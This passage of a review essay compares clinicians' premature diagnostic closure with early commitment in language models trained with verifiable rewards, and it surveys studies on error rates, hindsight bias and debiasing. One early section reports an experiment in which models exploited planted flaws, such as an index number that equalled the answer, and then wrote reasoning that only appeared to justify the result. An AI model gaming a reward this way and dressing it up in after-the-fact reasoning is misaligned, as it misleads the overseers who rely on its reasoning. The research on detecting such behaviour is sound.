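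Here *A* is the usual advantage and *η* sets the strength of the adjustment. With *η* set to 1, if the share of correct answers climbs steadily from 0 to 1, the sum in brackets is −0.7, so the attempt gains 0.7. If the model has the correct answer from the start and keeps it, the weights cancel and the attempt gains nothing. In practice, the method mostly gives a bonus for gradual progress, and a model that is right immediately misses the bonus but isn't penalized.

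Compared with ordinary GRPO, the adjustment raised accuracy from 19.1% to 61.1% on a hard version of Countdown and from 79.2% to 81.4% on an easier one. The adjustment also gives partial credit to failed attempts that come close to the correct answer along the way, so Gai and colleagues tested a version that applied it only to successful attempts. Accuracy on the hard problems still rose by 24 percentage points, more than half of the original gain. Gains on other tasks were smaller than on hard Countdown. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 71.7% to 77.5% on science questions. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, a small model went from solving 11 problems at least once in 64 tries to solving 13.

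The hard Countdown result strongly supports the view that how the reward is defined determines whether training causes early commitment. With the same model and underlying algorithm, changing what the training reinforced more than tripled accuracy and reduced premature confidence. The result also suggests that the model trained with the ordinary reward had become stuck in a harmful pattern of early commitment, since it solved only 24.0% of the problems even with 128 attempts at each.

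### When something gives the answer away

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, added flaws to RLVR to test whether they would lead to early commitment. In one setup, each mathematics problem had an index number that was also its answer. In another, the checker accepted any multiple of five as well as the correct answer. They trained small models with GRPO until the models earned more reward than a copy trained without the flaws. A response counted as a shortcut if it passed only because of the flaw.

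In shortcut responses, the model was confident of its answer near the start and then wrote reasoning that appeared to justify it. In genuine responses, which would have passed anyway, its confidence rose gradually. The researchers could often tell the two apart from this timing alone. When they measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed, a random shortcut response ranked above a random genuine one 92% of the time with the index numbers and 94% with the faulty checker. In tests on computer code, the figures were 72% and 74%.

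This is evidence that RLVR can produce early commitment when the training lets a model get the reward without solving the problem. It doesn't show that RLVR has this effect when the questions and the checker are sound. But medical data may well contain such flaws. Wu and colleagues found that unedited discharge summaries often reveal the diagnosis, and a model trained on them with RLVR could learn to look for it there, as these models learned to read the index number.

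### When settling early is a mistake

An answer that settles early can still be a good one. *Drop the Act* (2026) describes models that could give the correct answer partway through their reasoning but kept writing. In one school mathematics problem, a model continued for six unnecessary steps, and a version trained to stop sooner got the same correct answer.

It is also hard to tell when a model has decided on an answer. Some researchers train a small program to read the answer from the model's internal activity. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested this on problems where the reasoning mentions a wrong candidate before the final answer. For one model, the program correctly identified the next candidate mentioned in 97% of cases, but the final answer in only 22%, barely above the 19% expected by chance. Researchers using such a program could easily mistake a candidate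 the model is about to mention for its decision. Interrupting the model to ask for its answer avoids this problem, but even when that early answer matches the final one, the model might have dropped it if its checks had failed.

Ordinary RLVR on complete problems makes several small models less likely to abstain when a question has no answer, and on some tasks it makes models settle on an answer earlier. These effects alone do not establish premature closure in diagnosis. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), a study of models that search for documents, proposes that a model settles prematurely only if it does so before gathering or using evidence that would have changed its course. The training experiments gave models no way to gather such evidence. Models in the search study could gather it, but the study did not directly observe a model rejecting a correction.

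## How often clinicians close early

Researchers have measured premature closure in clinicians for about forty years, and their figures range from 10% to 79%. Much of the spread comes from using different denominators. Some figures are percentages of known errors and one is a percentage of simulated emergencies, but none is a percentage of ordinary diagnoses.

An early study, *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning* (Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini, 1985), gave physicians, residents and medical students three written case summaries and asked for a complete, precise list of each patient's problems, rather than starting from errors. It found that premature closure was frequent, that raters could recognize it reliably, and that it seemed equally common at every level of training. Al Essa and colleagues call this kind of measure indirect because it infers premature closure from an incomplete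 list. A student might also omit a problem through ignorance or haste.

### One hundred errors in internal medicine

The best-known count comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005). The researchers collected 100 cases of diagnostic error by internists, meaning a diagnosis that was unintentionally delayed, wrong or missed. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis made in life, hospitals' quality-assurance work, and voluntary reports. The researchers reviewed the records and interviewed the clinicians where they could. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths.

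They sorted the causes into three groups. No-fault errors include missing a disease that presents very atypically. System-related errors come from the organization, as when a patient misses an appointment and nobody tells them that their biopsy showed cancer. Cognitive errors come from the clinician's faulty knowledge, data gathering or synthesis (putting the findings together and checking the result). Premature closure is a type of faulty synthesis.

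Seven cases involved only no-fault errors. In the other 93, Graber and colleagues identified 548 system-related or cognitive factors, an average of 5.9 per case. Cognitive factors contributed to 74 of the 100 cases and system-related factors to 65, so 46 cases had both. Premature closure was the most common cause, while faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

With almost six factors per case, the most common factor in that ranking could still be absent from most cases. The sample contained only errors, mostly harmful ones that somebody had noticed. A physician's blog post, *Medical errors and role of premature closure* (2005), adds that the cases came from five academic referral hospitals, where doctors probably had reasonable time for each patient. The blogger suspected errors would look different in practices where doctors see someone every five to ten minutes.

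Later work sometimes repeats the ranking without these qualifications. *Swapping Horses Midstream* (Eva, Link and colleagues, 2010) begins by stating that researchers have identified premature closure as "the single most common cause of diagnostic error".

### Test cases with a known answer

Test cases let researchers count right answers as well as wrong ones. Braun and colleagues gave 88 medical students eight computer-based cases of breathlessness. The students could open the history, the physical examination and ten kinds of test in any order, and had to explain each diagnosis. They were wrong in 304 of 704 attempts. The researchers assigned each error a single cause and attributed 29 to premature closure, which is 10% of the errors and 4% of all attempts.

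One student, for example, diagnosed a blood clot in the lung because of the patient's risk factors, youth and sudden symptoms, but the patient was hyperventilating. The students more often went wrong because they couldn't interpret a test such as an electrocardiogram (24% of errors) or didn't know enough about the disease (16%).

Frey, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, used the same method with 24 physicians, mostly from Germany and the United States, and five cases of hormone disorders. None specialized in endocrinology. The physicians were wrong in 52 of 111 attempts, and the researchers attributed nine of these errors to premature closure, which is 17% of the errors and 8% of the attempts. In one of the nine, a physician diagnosed migraine without opening any laboratory results or scans. The patient had primary aldosteronism, a hormonal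 cause of high blood pressure.

Six of the nine came from a single case, a rare adrenal tumor, so the 17% depends heavily on which cases the researchers picked. They also chose the five cases that had caused the most errors in a pilot. That suits a study of errors, but it makes the overall error rate of 47% a poor guide to ordinary practice. The physicians' confidence wouldn't have helped identify the errors, since its median was 8 out of 10 whether they were right or wrong.

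Both teams looked for causes only in the wrong answers. The students presumably made some of their 400 correct diagnoses hastily and on little evidence, but nobody counted how many.

### Simulated emergencies

In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017) reviewed videos of 25 interns, in their first year after medical school, leading 70 simulated emergencies at an Australian hospital. They scored every session, whether or not the intern reached the right diagnosis. The patient was a mannequin, and actors played the nurses and senior doctors. The four scenarios were fluid in the lungs from heart failure, internal bleeding after bowel surgery, an opioid overdose caused by a prescribing error, and low blood sugar in a fasting diabetic.

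The mannequin or a nurse asked questions such as "what's wrong with me doctor?" to reveal the intern's thinking. Two critical-care specialists then rated the videos for seven kinds of cognitive error, and counted an error only if they agreed. They found search satisficing in 90% of sessions, premature closure in 78.6% and anchoring in 75.7%.

Yet the interns reached the correct diagnosis in 57 of the 70 sessions. The raters found premature closure in 55 sessions (78.6%), so at least 42 sessions had both premature closure and a correct diagnosis. This means at least three quarters of the premature closures these raters scored ended in the right answer, and a study that selected cases by their diagnostic errors would have missed them.

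The raters' questionnaire partly explains the high figure. It had two items for premature closure. Raters judged whether the intern had failed to consider a thorough differential diagnosis, and whether the intern tended to anchor on a salient feature early. The second item is closer to the usual definition of anchoring. An intern who quickly recognized an overdose and gave the antidote might be rated badly on both, although acting that quickly could be right in an emergency.

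### Errors that physicians remember

Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, surveyed 130 physicians just before workshops on learning from diagnostic errors. Each physician described their most memorable diagnostic error and used written definitions to mark which of ten biases had contributed to it. Seventy-eight (60%) chose anchoring and 76 (58.5%) chose premature closure.

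These physicians could choose as many biases as they liked, and they chose 3.08 on average. Premature closure made up 19% of the total of about 400 choices, close to the 17% that Frey and colleagues found when they allowed one cause per error. The comparison is rough, because the Japanese list contained only biases, while Frey and colleagues' list included gaps in knowledge. Still, it suggests that much of the difference between 17% and 58.5% comes from how many choices each study allowed.

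Physicians also remember some errors more readily than others. Watari and colleagues had predicted that physicians would recall rare diseases, but most described common ones or unusual presentations of them. They suggest that physicians tend to remember errors vividly because of painful or sad emotions, more than because the disease was hard to diagnose. Nearly half of the errors happened in emergency departments, and many of the physicians were recalling their first years of practice. A larger sample doesn't remove this problem. Schiff, Hasan and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic error in medicine*, gathered 583 errors by asking clinicians to report three cases each, but these too were errors that clinicians had noticed, remembered and been willing to report.

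### Hospital records

Record reviews can start from patients instead of errors. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of adults admitted to the internal medicine wards of five Swiss hospitals in 2022, in random order, until at least 50 patients with a diagnostic error had been found. Of the 347 patients reviewed, 52 (15%) had at least one diagnostic error. The errors harmed 43 of those 52 patients.

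The researchers classified causes by the step at which diagnosis failed and did not use premature closure as a label. The nearest equivalent was failing to consider the correct diagnosis, or considering it late, which they found in 40 of the 52 patients (77%). In 26 (50%), clinicians had given too much weight to a competing diagnosis. These are 12% and 7% of all 347 patients.

One patient arrived with a fever and a red, swollen, blistered leg. The doctors diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and gave antibiotics. When the patient got worse overnight, they suspected a clot in the lung, which they hadn't been able to rule out because an iodine allergy prevented the usual scan. The patient had necrotizing fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue under the skin, and needed emergency surgery the next morning. The reviewers recorded that the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis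 and had given too much weight to a competing one.

Neither category is the same as premature closure. A doctor can fail to consider a disease because they have never heard of it, or consider it late because the early signs suggested a different one. The reviewers also found an average of 6.7 contributing factors per error, so a factor could appear in most cases without being the main cause of any.

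Even deciding which patients had suffered an error was difficult. The two reviewers independently agreed on an error in only 18 patients. They disagreed or were unsure about another 48, of which 32 were classified as errors after discussion with senior colleagues. These published counts add up to 50 errors, two short of the reported total. The reviewers' agreement had a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A second measure, which is less sensitive to errors being rare, gave 0.84.

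Marx and colleagues note that a recent review using similar methods found errors in 7% of medical inpatients at a single US hospital. US studies of high-risk groups, such as patients who died or moved to intensive care, found errors in 6% to 23%. The Swiss team counted some missed opportunities even when no one established a final diagnosis, which may explain part of the difference.

Many reviews look only where errors are likely instead of taking a random sample. I.M. Matters (2013) describes one that found 190 errors at two US sites by searching electronic records for unexpected return visits after a primary care appointment. That search might well have caught the man with the painful foot, who kept coming back, but it would miss a misdiagnosed patient who recovered anyway or went to another hospital. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (2025), a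 review of research on emergency care, mentions a study of patients who moved to intensive care after an earlier diagnosis proved inconsistent with a later one. Premature closure was also the most prominent bias in that study, but these patients too were chosen because something had gone wrong.

| Study | Share of errors | Share of all cases | Causes allowed per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues, students | 10% of 304 | 4% of 704 attempts | One |
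| Frey and colleagues, physicians | 17% of 52 | 8% of 111 attempts | One |
| Watari and colleagues, remembered errors | 58.5% of 130 | Unknown | Several |
| Marx and colleagues, correct diagnosis considered late or not at all | 77% of 52 patients | 12% of 347 patients | Several |
| Prakash and colleagues, simulations | Not reported | 78.6% of 70 sessions | Several |

Prakash and colleagues looked for premature closure in every session, but the other percentages in the "all cases" column include only cases that ended in error.

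### Judging a diagnosis after the outcome is known

In most of these counts, someone who knows the correct diagnosis decides whether the clinician stopped too soon. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) tested how well physicians make this kind of judgment in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*. They gave 37 physicians eight written accounts of a diagnosis and a list of cognitive biases, and asked which biases were present. The outcome implied that the diagnosis was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half.

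The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They reported individual biases between 73% and 125% more often when the diagnosis seemed wrong. This is hindsight bias, in which people who know that a diagnosis failed find faults in the reasoning that they would otherwise have overlooked or accepted.

The physicians also disagreed about which biases had occurred. Kappa for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, so their agreement was hardly better than chance. Inexperience with the subject can't easily explain this, because Zwaan and colleagues recruited members of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine. But the cases were deliberately ambiguous, and agreement might be better on obvious ones.

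These results seem to conflict with the high agreement in some of the prevalence studies. Braun and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 for their causes of error, and Frey and colleagues report 0.79. But in those studies two members of one team applied the same written scheme to short explanations of answers they knew to be wrong, and in the endocrinology study the second rater had helped develop the scheme. Their agreement means that they applied their rules consistently. It doesn't mean that an outside expert would call the same errors premature closure, or that the raters would have seen nothing wrong with the same reasoning if the diagnosis had been right.

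Outcomes also affect how experienced doctors grade the decision as a whole. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (2025), 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10, where a 5 counted as insufficient. Each case had two versions that differed only in a final sentence giving a good or bad outcome. The average score was 6.26 with a good outcome and 5.25 with a bad one.

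Giving reviewers the full record may not reduce hindsight bias. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024), a study of emergency cases, suggests that more information may increase it, because reviewers can search for signs that fit the bad outcome. For example, an unusual heart tracing may look like an obvious warning afterwards even if it was too nonspecific to act on at the time. Marx and colleagues tried to limit this bias by reading each record in chronological order, but they still list it as a limitation.

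Premature closure may also be blamed for errors that have other causes. Braun and colleagues suggest that Graber's team may have had too little information to detect gaps in knowledge, and so attributed some of them to premature closure. A doctor who has never learned about a disease can't consider it, and from the record alone this looks the same as forgetting to consider it.

### Measuring behavior instead

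A few researchers avoid labels by recording what clinicians do as a case unfolds. Eva and colleagues showed 256 practicing physicians a simulated patient with possible heart disease, asked for a first impression halfway through and a diagnosis at the end, and studied who changed their minds. The physicians' certainty about their first impression was unrelated to whether they changed it. Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017) looked separately at how many rounds of information a clinician requests and whether they switch diagnosis when the new information contradicts it, two behaviors that the term "premature closure" tends to combine. But a clinician who keeps a correct first impression hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, so neither behavior is a direct measure of premature closure.

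Al Essa and colleagues measured how long 58 medical students spent reading 12 written cases, some of which included a detail that suggested the wrong disease. In one case, a man with cirrhosis had once had surgery for prostate cancer. When the misleading detail came at the start, average accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reading time fell from 0.49 to 0.44 seconds per word. When it came at the end, reading time didn't change significantly.

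The researchers describe this as the first direct measurement of premature closure, though they acknowledge that students who were only looking for confirmation might also read faster. They had also told the students to hurry and said that first impressions are often correct, which could have enlarged the effect. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment, writes that premature closure usually means ending an encounter before gathering the critical data. These students could not do that, because they saw the whole case before answering.

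### The diagnoses nobody counts

Even if reviewers could always tell whether premature closure had contributed to an error, the share of errors involving it would not show how often clinicians close early or how dangerous it is when they do.

An example with invented numbers shows why. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, typical estimates of the overall diagnostic error rate are 10% to 15%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 diagnoses are wrong, and reviewers correctly find that the clinician closed early in 30 of those 100. Both columns below fit these numbers.

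| | If early closure is common | If early closure is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses closed early | 300 | 60 |
| Wrong among those | 30 (10%) | 30 (50%) |
| Wrong among the rest | 70 of 700 (10%) | 70 of 940 (7%) |
| Share of errors with early closure | 30% | 30% |

In the first column, clinicians who close early are wrong no more often than those who don't, so the data give no reason to blame early closure for any of the errors. In the second column, half of the diagnoses that clinicians close early are wrong. Reviewers who examined only the 100 errors couldn't tell the two situations apart, because the columns differ in the diagnoses that clinicians closed early and got right.

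To measure how often clinicians close early, researchers would need a random sample of consultations, including successful ones. Reviewers who didn't know the outcome would have to judge whether the clinician had enough evidence when committing to a diagnosis, using a stated standard for how much was enough. Marx and colleagues had a suitable sample but looked for causes only where they had found an error. Prakash and colleagues also scored successes, but they used four staged emergencies, and the raters knew the answers.

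Premature closure is one of the cognitive causes to which researchers most often attribute diagnostic errors, at least those of practicing physicians. Its rate per diagnosis is unknown, so there is no general human baseline to compare with a language model's rate.

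## Why clinicians close early, and whether debiasing helps

Doctors usually think of a diagnosis early, and often it is the right one. In one experiment, primary care physicians had the correct diagnosis in 78% of cases from the patient's main complaint alone. In another, emergency physicians came up with a quarter of their hypotheses before meeting the patient. An early idea does harm when it is wrong and the doctor stops testing it too soon. Some researchers blame this on unchecked intuition, and others on gaps in medical knowledge.

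### Two explanations

Most researchers on both sides accept dual-process theory, which describes two kinds of thinking. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues describe System 1 as the rapid, largely automatic retrieval of possible diagnoses, mostly from experience, and System 2 as the slower, deliberate use of formal knowledge to reach a conclusion. When a man arrives sweating and clutching his chest, a clinician using System 1 might think "heart attack" at once, while one using System 2 would compare his findings with those expected in each disease on a list.

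Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician who cataloged 32 diagnostic biases, is the best-known advocate of the first explanation, that System 1 jumps to a diagnosis and System 2 fails to check it. He proposes teaching doctors early in their careers to monitor their own thinking, notice when a bias is likely and counter it. This view is still common in teaching. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025), a lecture for first-year residents, attributes medical errors largely to "errors of cognition rather than lack of knowledge".

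Norman and Eva (2010), in *Diagnostic error and clinical reasoning*, re-examined this consensus. According to the second explanation, both systems make mistakes, and a doctor who doesn't know which findings separate two similar diseases gains little from thinking longer. Monteiro, in *How do doctors / nurses / paramedics / physician assistants etc. think?*, adds that many of the psychology experiments behind the idea of cognitive bias deliberately recruited people without relevant knowledge. These experiments are therefore a weak guide to what trained doctors do in their own field.

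*Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) replies to Norman's side and defends teaching about biases. It points out that clinical reasoning is fast and that doctors rarely write down the steps and may not be aware of them. Biases are therefore easy to miss, but it is also hard to show that a bias caused any particular error.

The two explanations make different predictions. If unchecked intuition causes the errors, doctors should make more of them when hurried or distracted, and fewer after learning to recognize biases. If missing knowledge causes them, speed should matter little, and doctors should improve mainly by learning more about the diseases.

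### What the triage nurse wrote

Some of the best evidence for the first explanation comes from real patients. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments by people with heart failure who were short of breath. Both heart failure and pulmonary embolism, a dangerous clot in the lung, cause breathlessness. Before the physician sees a patient, a triage nurse records the reason for the visit. The nurse's note mentioned heart failure in only 4.1% of these visits.

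The researchers compared visits to the same physician and adjusted for recorded differences between the patients.

| Outcome | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for pulmonary embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
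| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last row shows that about as many patients turned out to have a clot when the nurse's note mentioned heart failure as when it didn't. If nurses had mentioned heart failure mainly when a clot was less likely, fewer of those patients should have had one. Physicians therefore seem to have tested less because of a note that gave little or no information about the risk.

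However, patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had, on average, more severe heart failure and fewer recorded signs of a clot than the other patients, and the adjustment may have missed other differences. Some may have told both the nurse and the physician that their heart problem had flared up again, and Ly and colleagues can't rule out that this influenced the physicians more than the note did. The evidence of delayed diagnosis also rests on very few patients. Before adjustment, about two of the roughly 4,400 patients with such a note received an embolism diagnosis in the emergency department, compared with about eleven expected at the other group's rate. Ly and colleagues think anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis overall.

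Still, these physicians must have known about pulmonary embolism, because they tested for it more often when the note didn't mention heart failure. *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), a small experiment, also found that how a case was framed affected whether participants identified a particular diagnosis and whether they listed it first. Norman's side could answer that physicians who better understood which findings distinguish a clot from heart failure would be harder to mislead. Ly and colleagues suggest improving that knowledge and giving physicians the patient's symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis.

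### Hurry and interruptions

The evidence on speed mostly favors the second explanation. Clinicians tend to be quicker on cases they get right, but this is weak evidence because easy cases take less time and produce fewer errors. Experiments that control how people work are more informative. Ilgen, Bowen and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 393 medical students, trainees and faculty either to give their first impression of written cases or to work through a directed search for alternatives. The two groups were about equally accurate.

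Hurry and distraction ought to matter most in emergency medicine. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, write that emergency physicians must manage several patients at once and act quickly on incomplete information, and that up to one in five of their diagnoses may be wrong. But Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, could not show that interruptions made residents less accurate. They interrupted residents with puzzles in one experiment and with realistic requests from colleagues in another, and added time pressure in a third. The experiments had only 42, 78 and 30 participants, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

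Extreme time pressure does seem to cause errors. In an experiment where participants were repeatedly told they were falling behind, novices became less accurate. Alajaji and colleagues mention research that attributes the effect of time pressure to stress and to doctors thinking of fewer possible diagnoses. Thinking of fewer diagnoses is close to premature closure.

What doctors spend their time on may matter more than the total time they spend. In the endocrinology cases, Frey and colleagues found that physicians spent a median of 250 seconds on laboratory results and scans when they got the diagnosis right, and 199 seconds when they got it wrong. Time spent on the history and physical examination didn't differ significantly.

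### When doctors never learn the outcome

Lack of feedback may also be a cause, and it is compatible with both explanations. Clinicians often don't find out how a case ended, so they may never learn that they stopped too soon or lacked a crucial piece of knowledge. If so, their confidence should be a poor guide to their accuracy.

In one experiment, 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases, each presented in four stages, from the patient's history to the definitive test results. At each stage they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. More confident physicians also requested fewer additional tests, as one would expect if overconfidence leads to premature closure. The internists did ask for more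 reference materials on the harder cases, so they had some awareness of the difficulty.

Other experiments also suggest that doctors have a weak sense of when they are wrong. In one, residents diagnosed cases as quickly as they could and then chose which ones to review. They took longer on the cases they got wrong and were more likely to return to them, but they changed their diagnosis in only 8% of those cases.

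None of these studies shows that slow or missing feedback causes premature closure. They compared confidence with accuracy without varying what the doctors knew about their earlier patients. In a direct test, researchers would promptly tell some clinicians how their patients fared, give others the usual feedback, and measure how much evidence each group gathered before committing to a diagnosis. Without such a trial, we know only that poor feedback and early closure both occur in medicine.

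The closest evidence comes from teaching. *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* (2026) followed 1,066 first- and second-year students at five North American medical schools through 12,400 simulated cases. After each case, a program scored their work and gave feedback. With practice, the students justified their diagnoses better, ordered better tests and made fewer misdiagnoses. But the study was observational, and the students were also learning medicine elsewhere. It also didn't compare prompt feedback with delayed feedback.

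Feedback can also fail to correct a diagnosis when doctors do get it. Each return visit by the man with the painful foot was a sign that his diagnosis might be wrong, but his doctors didn't change it.

A lack of feedback may help explain why doctors commit early, but that explanation doesn't fully apply to language models. RLVR scores every answer immediately, so a lack of feedback during that training can't be what makes a model commit early. If the training is to blame, the more likely cause is that the scoring rewards guessing, or that each training problem includes all the information needed to solve it.

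### Teaching doctors about biases

Croskerry's proposed remedy is the cognitive forcing strategy, a deliberate mental step that counters a particular bias. One example is looking for a second fracture after finding the first. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested the approach on 191 senior medical students. A group of 145 attended a 90-minute seminar on search satisficing and availability bias (the tendency to choose a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind), and the other 46 had no seminar. More than three weeks later, both groups diagnosed six test cases as part of an exam.

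Two cases had a second problem to find, such as a dislocated finger alongside a broken hand bone. The seminar made little difference in these cases, where 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for a second diagnosis. Two more cases had no second problem, but 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others still named a second diagnosis. In the last two cases, the correct diagnosis was uncommon, and 45% of each group identified it.

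Students who named a second diagnosis in cases with nothing further to find apparently couldn't tell a normal finding from an abnormal one. They hadn't stopped searching too early, and a reminder to keep looking can't fix their error.

The researchers assigned whole groups of students by date instead of randomizing them, and the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. A single seminar may also be too little training. An earlier pilot by Sherbino, Yip and colleagues tested most of its 56 students immediately after the training, and they still applied it poorly.

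Some studies had better results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) describes a randomized trial in which mental health professionals made fewer errors in written cases of possible bipolar disorder in children after learning about biases and how to counter them. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* (2026) cites a study in which final-year medical students did better on five cases after similar teaching, although it was a quasi-experiment. In both studies, the researchers built the cases around common biases, which makes a bias easier to spot than it would be in a clinic, where most cases aren't designed to mislead.

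Tangen, Saeri and colleagues (2025) combined 41 randomized trials of debiasing training in education generally. The training reduced biases by 0.26 standard deviations, so the average trained person was less biased than about 60% of untrained people. But the outcome was how likely people were to commit a bias, not whether doctors reached the right diagnosis.

Teaching with cases that led to an error or a lawsuit doesn't seem to help much either. In *Using clinical cases with diagnostic errors and malpractice claims* (2025), trainee general practitioners and their supervisors who learned from such cases later diagnosed about as well as colleagues who had learned from neutral versions.

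### Checklists and reminders to slow down

A checklist can prompt doctors during a case, so they don't have to remember what they learned in a seminar. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, designed one called SLOW. Doctors using it consider whether they are sure, what is lacking, what would support the opposite conclusion and what the worst case would be. In a randomized trial with ten online cases, participants who used SLOW got an average of 2.8 right, compared with 3.1 for those who didn't.

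The checklist didn't significantly slow participants down either. About three quarters of the people who started the trial dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving fewer than half the planned number. O'Sullivan and Schofield also interviewed 20 doctors and students who thought aloud as they worked. Those who used the checklist liked it, and some made safer plans even when their diagnosis stayed wrong. Doctors' own impressions are therefore a poor test of whether debiasing makes them more accurate.

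Checklists that contain medical knowledge look more promising. One experiment compared a debiasing checklist, with questions such as whether the doctor had considered the flaws of mental shortcuts, to a list of 25 diagnoses that could explain the case. Only the list of diagnoses significantly improved accuracy. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman, Gunput and colleagues, 2022) combined 26 studies of tools meant to improve clinical reasoning at work and found a small average improvement.

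An AI system could also prompt a doctor to reconsider. Al Essa and colleagues list AI among the proposed ways to prevent premature closure, but none of the trials described here tested it. Judging by the two checklists, a system that names an overlooked disease or finding should help more than one that only tells the doctor to think again.

### Reflection and similar diseases

Structured reflection has the best record of the debiasing methods tested in doctors. In a version developed by Sílvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and their collaborators, doctors make an initial diagnosis, then return to the case and list the findings that support it, those that contradict it, and those they would expect but don't see. They do the same for other plausible diagnoses, then decide whether to change their initial one.

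In a 2010 experiment, Mamede's team showed residents cases, then new ones that looked similar but had different diagnoses. When the residents answered quickly, the earlier cases misled them. Structured reflection on the same cases made them more accurate. A later systematic review of 28 studies on improving diagnostic reasoning found that guided reflection was the most consistently successful method, although most participants were early in their careers.

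In one experiment, careful analysis helped residents only with complex cases and students only with simple ones. Presumably the residents didn't need help with simple cases, and the students didn't know enough to solve complex ones however long they thought. The details of the method may matter too. The directed search that Ilgen and colleagues tested was similar but had no overall effect, possibly because it didn't require participants to look for findings that supported alternative diagnoses.

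Reflection is also easier in an experiment than in a clinic. Participants usually have the whole case in writing and an instruction to review it. A busy doctor has to notice that a diagnosis needs a second look. The experiment in which residents chose what to review suggests that reviews doctors initiate themselves rarely lead to a correction.

Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, tried to avoid this problem by teaching the relevant knowledge in advance. They randomly assigned 91 residents at eight Brazilian hospitals to practice on diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhea. For two hours, the residents compared similar diseases, listed the findings that separate them, and checked their lists against experts' lists.

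A week later, the researchers tried to mislead them. Each resident saw a case of either viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhea. They all then diagnosed three new jaundice cases and three new diarrhea cases, none of which was viral hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease. Each resident had practiced on one of the two groups of diseases, so the results fall into four cells. Scores run from 0 to 1.

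| | After a misleading similar case | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Had practiced on that group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Had practiced on the other group | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The misleading case clearly hurt residents who had not practiced on the relevant diseases, but made almost no difference to those who had. Without a misleading case, practice added only 0.05, which was not statistically significant, so the benefit was mainly protection against being misled. The trial tested only two groups of diseases, in written cases, a week after the training.

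### Habit or knowledge

These trials suggest that general warnings about biases do little to improve diagnostic accuracy, and that knowledge of particular diseases does more. Bias may still matter, because a habit that causes errors can persist after a 90-minute seminar. Sherbino and colleagues cite evidence that experienced physicians can be prone to favoring whichever diagnosis the early findings suggest. They propose that forcing strategies might help experts more than novices, a possibility that trials on students can't rule out.

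The success of reflection is also hard to explain if most errors come from missing knowledge, because reflection gives a doctor no new facts. A resident who corrects a diagnosis after rereading the same case must already have had the knowledge and failed to use it, which is close to what Croskerry describes. Norman's side replies that reflection works by making doctors retrieve and reorganize what they know. The two sides seem to be describing the same event in different terms.

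The Brazilian trial suggests that the explanations fit together, with a first impression creating the risk of an error and knowledge largely determining whether the doctor makes it. All the residents saw a misleading case, but it lowered scores only among those who hadn't practiced on the relevant diseases. Al Essa and colleagues similarly argue that doctors who know the distinguishing findings are less likely to be misled.

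Different biases may also need different remedies. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) argues that a structured delay or a list of alternatives may be enough to reduce anchoring, while confirmation bias often requires a deliberate search for contrary evidence. A trial that teaches one method and tests several biases together could miss a benefit limited to one of them.

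Most of these trials have a more serious limitation as evidence about premature closure, because they gave participants the complete case and so nobody could fail to order the decisive test. Ly and colleagues measured testing but didn't try to change it. So it is still unclear whether reflection or better knowledge would make a doctor examine a painful foot more thoroughly.

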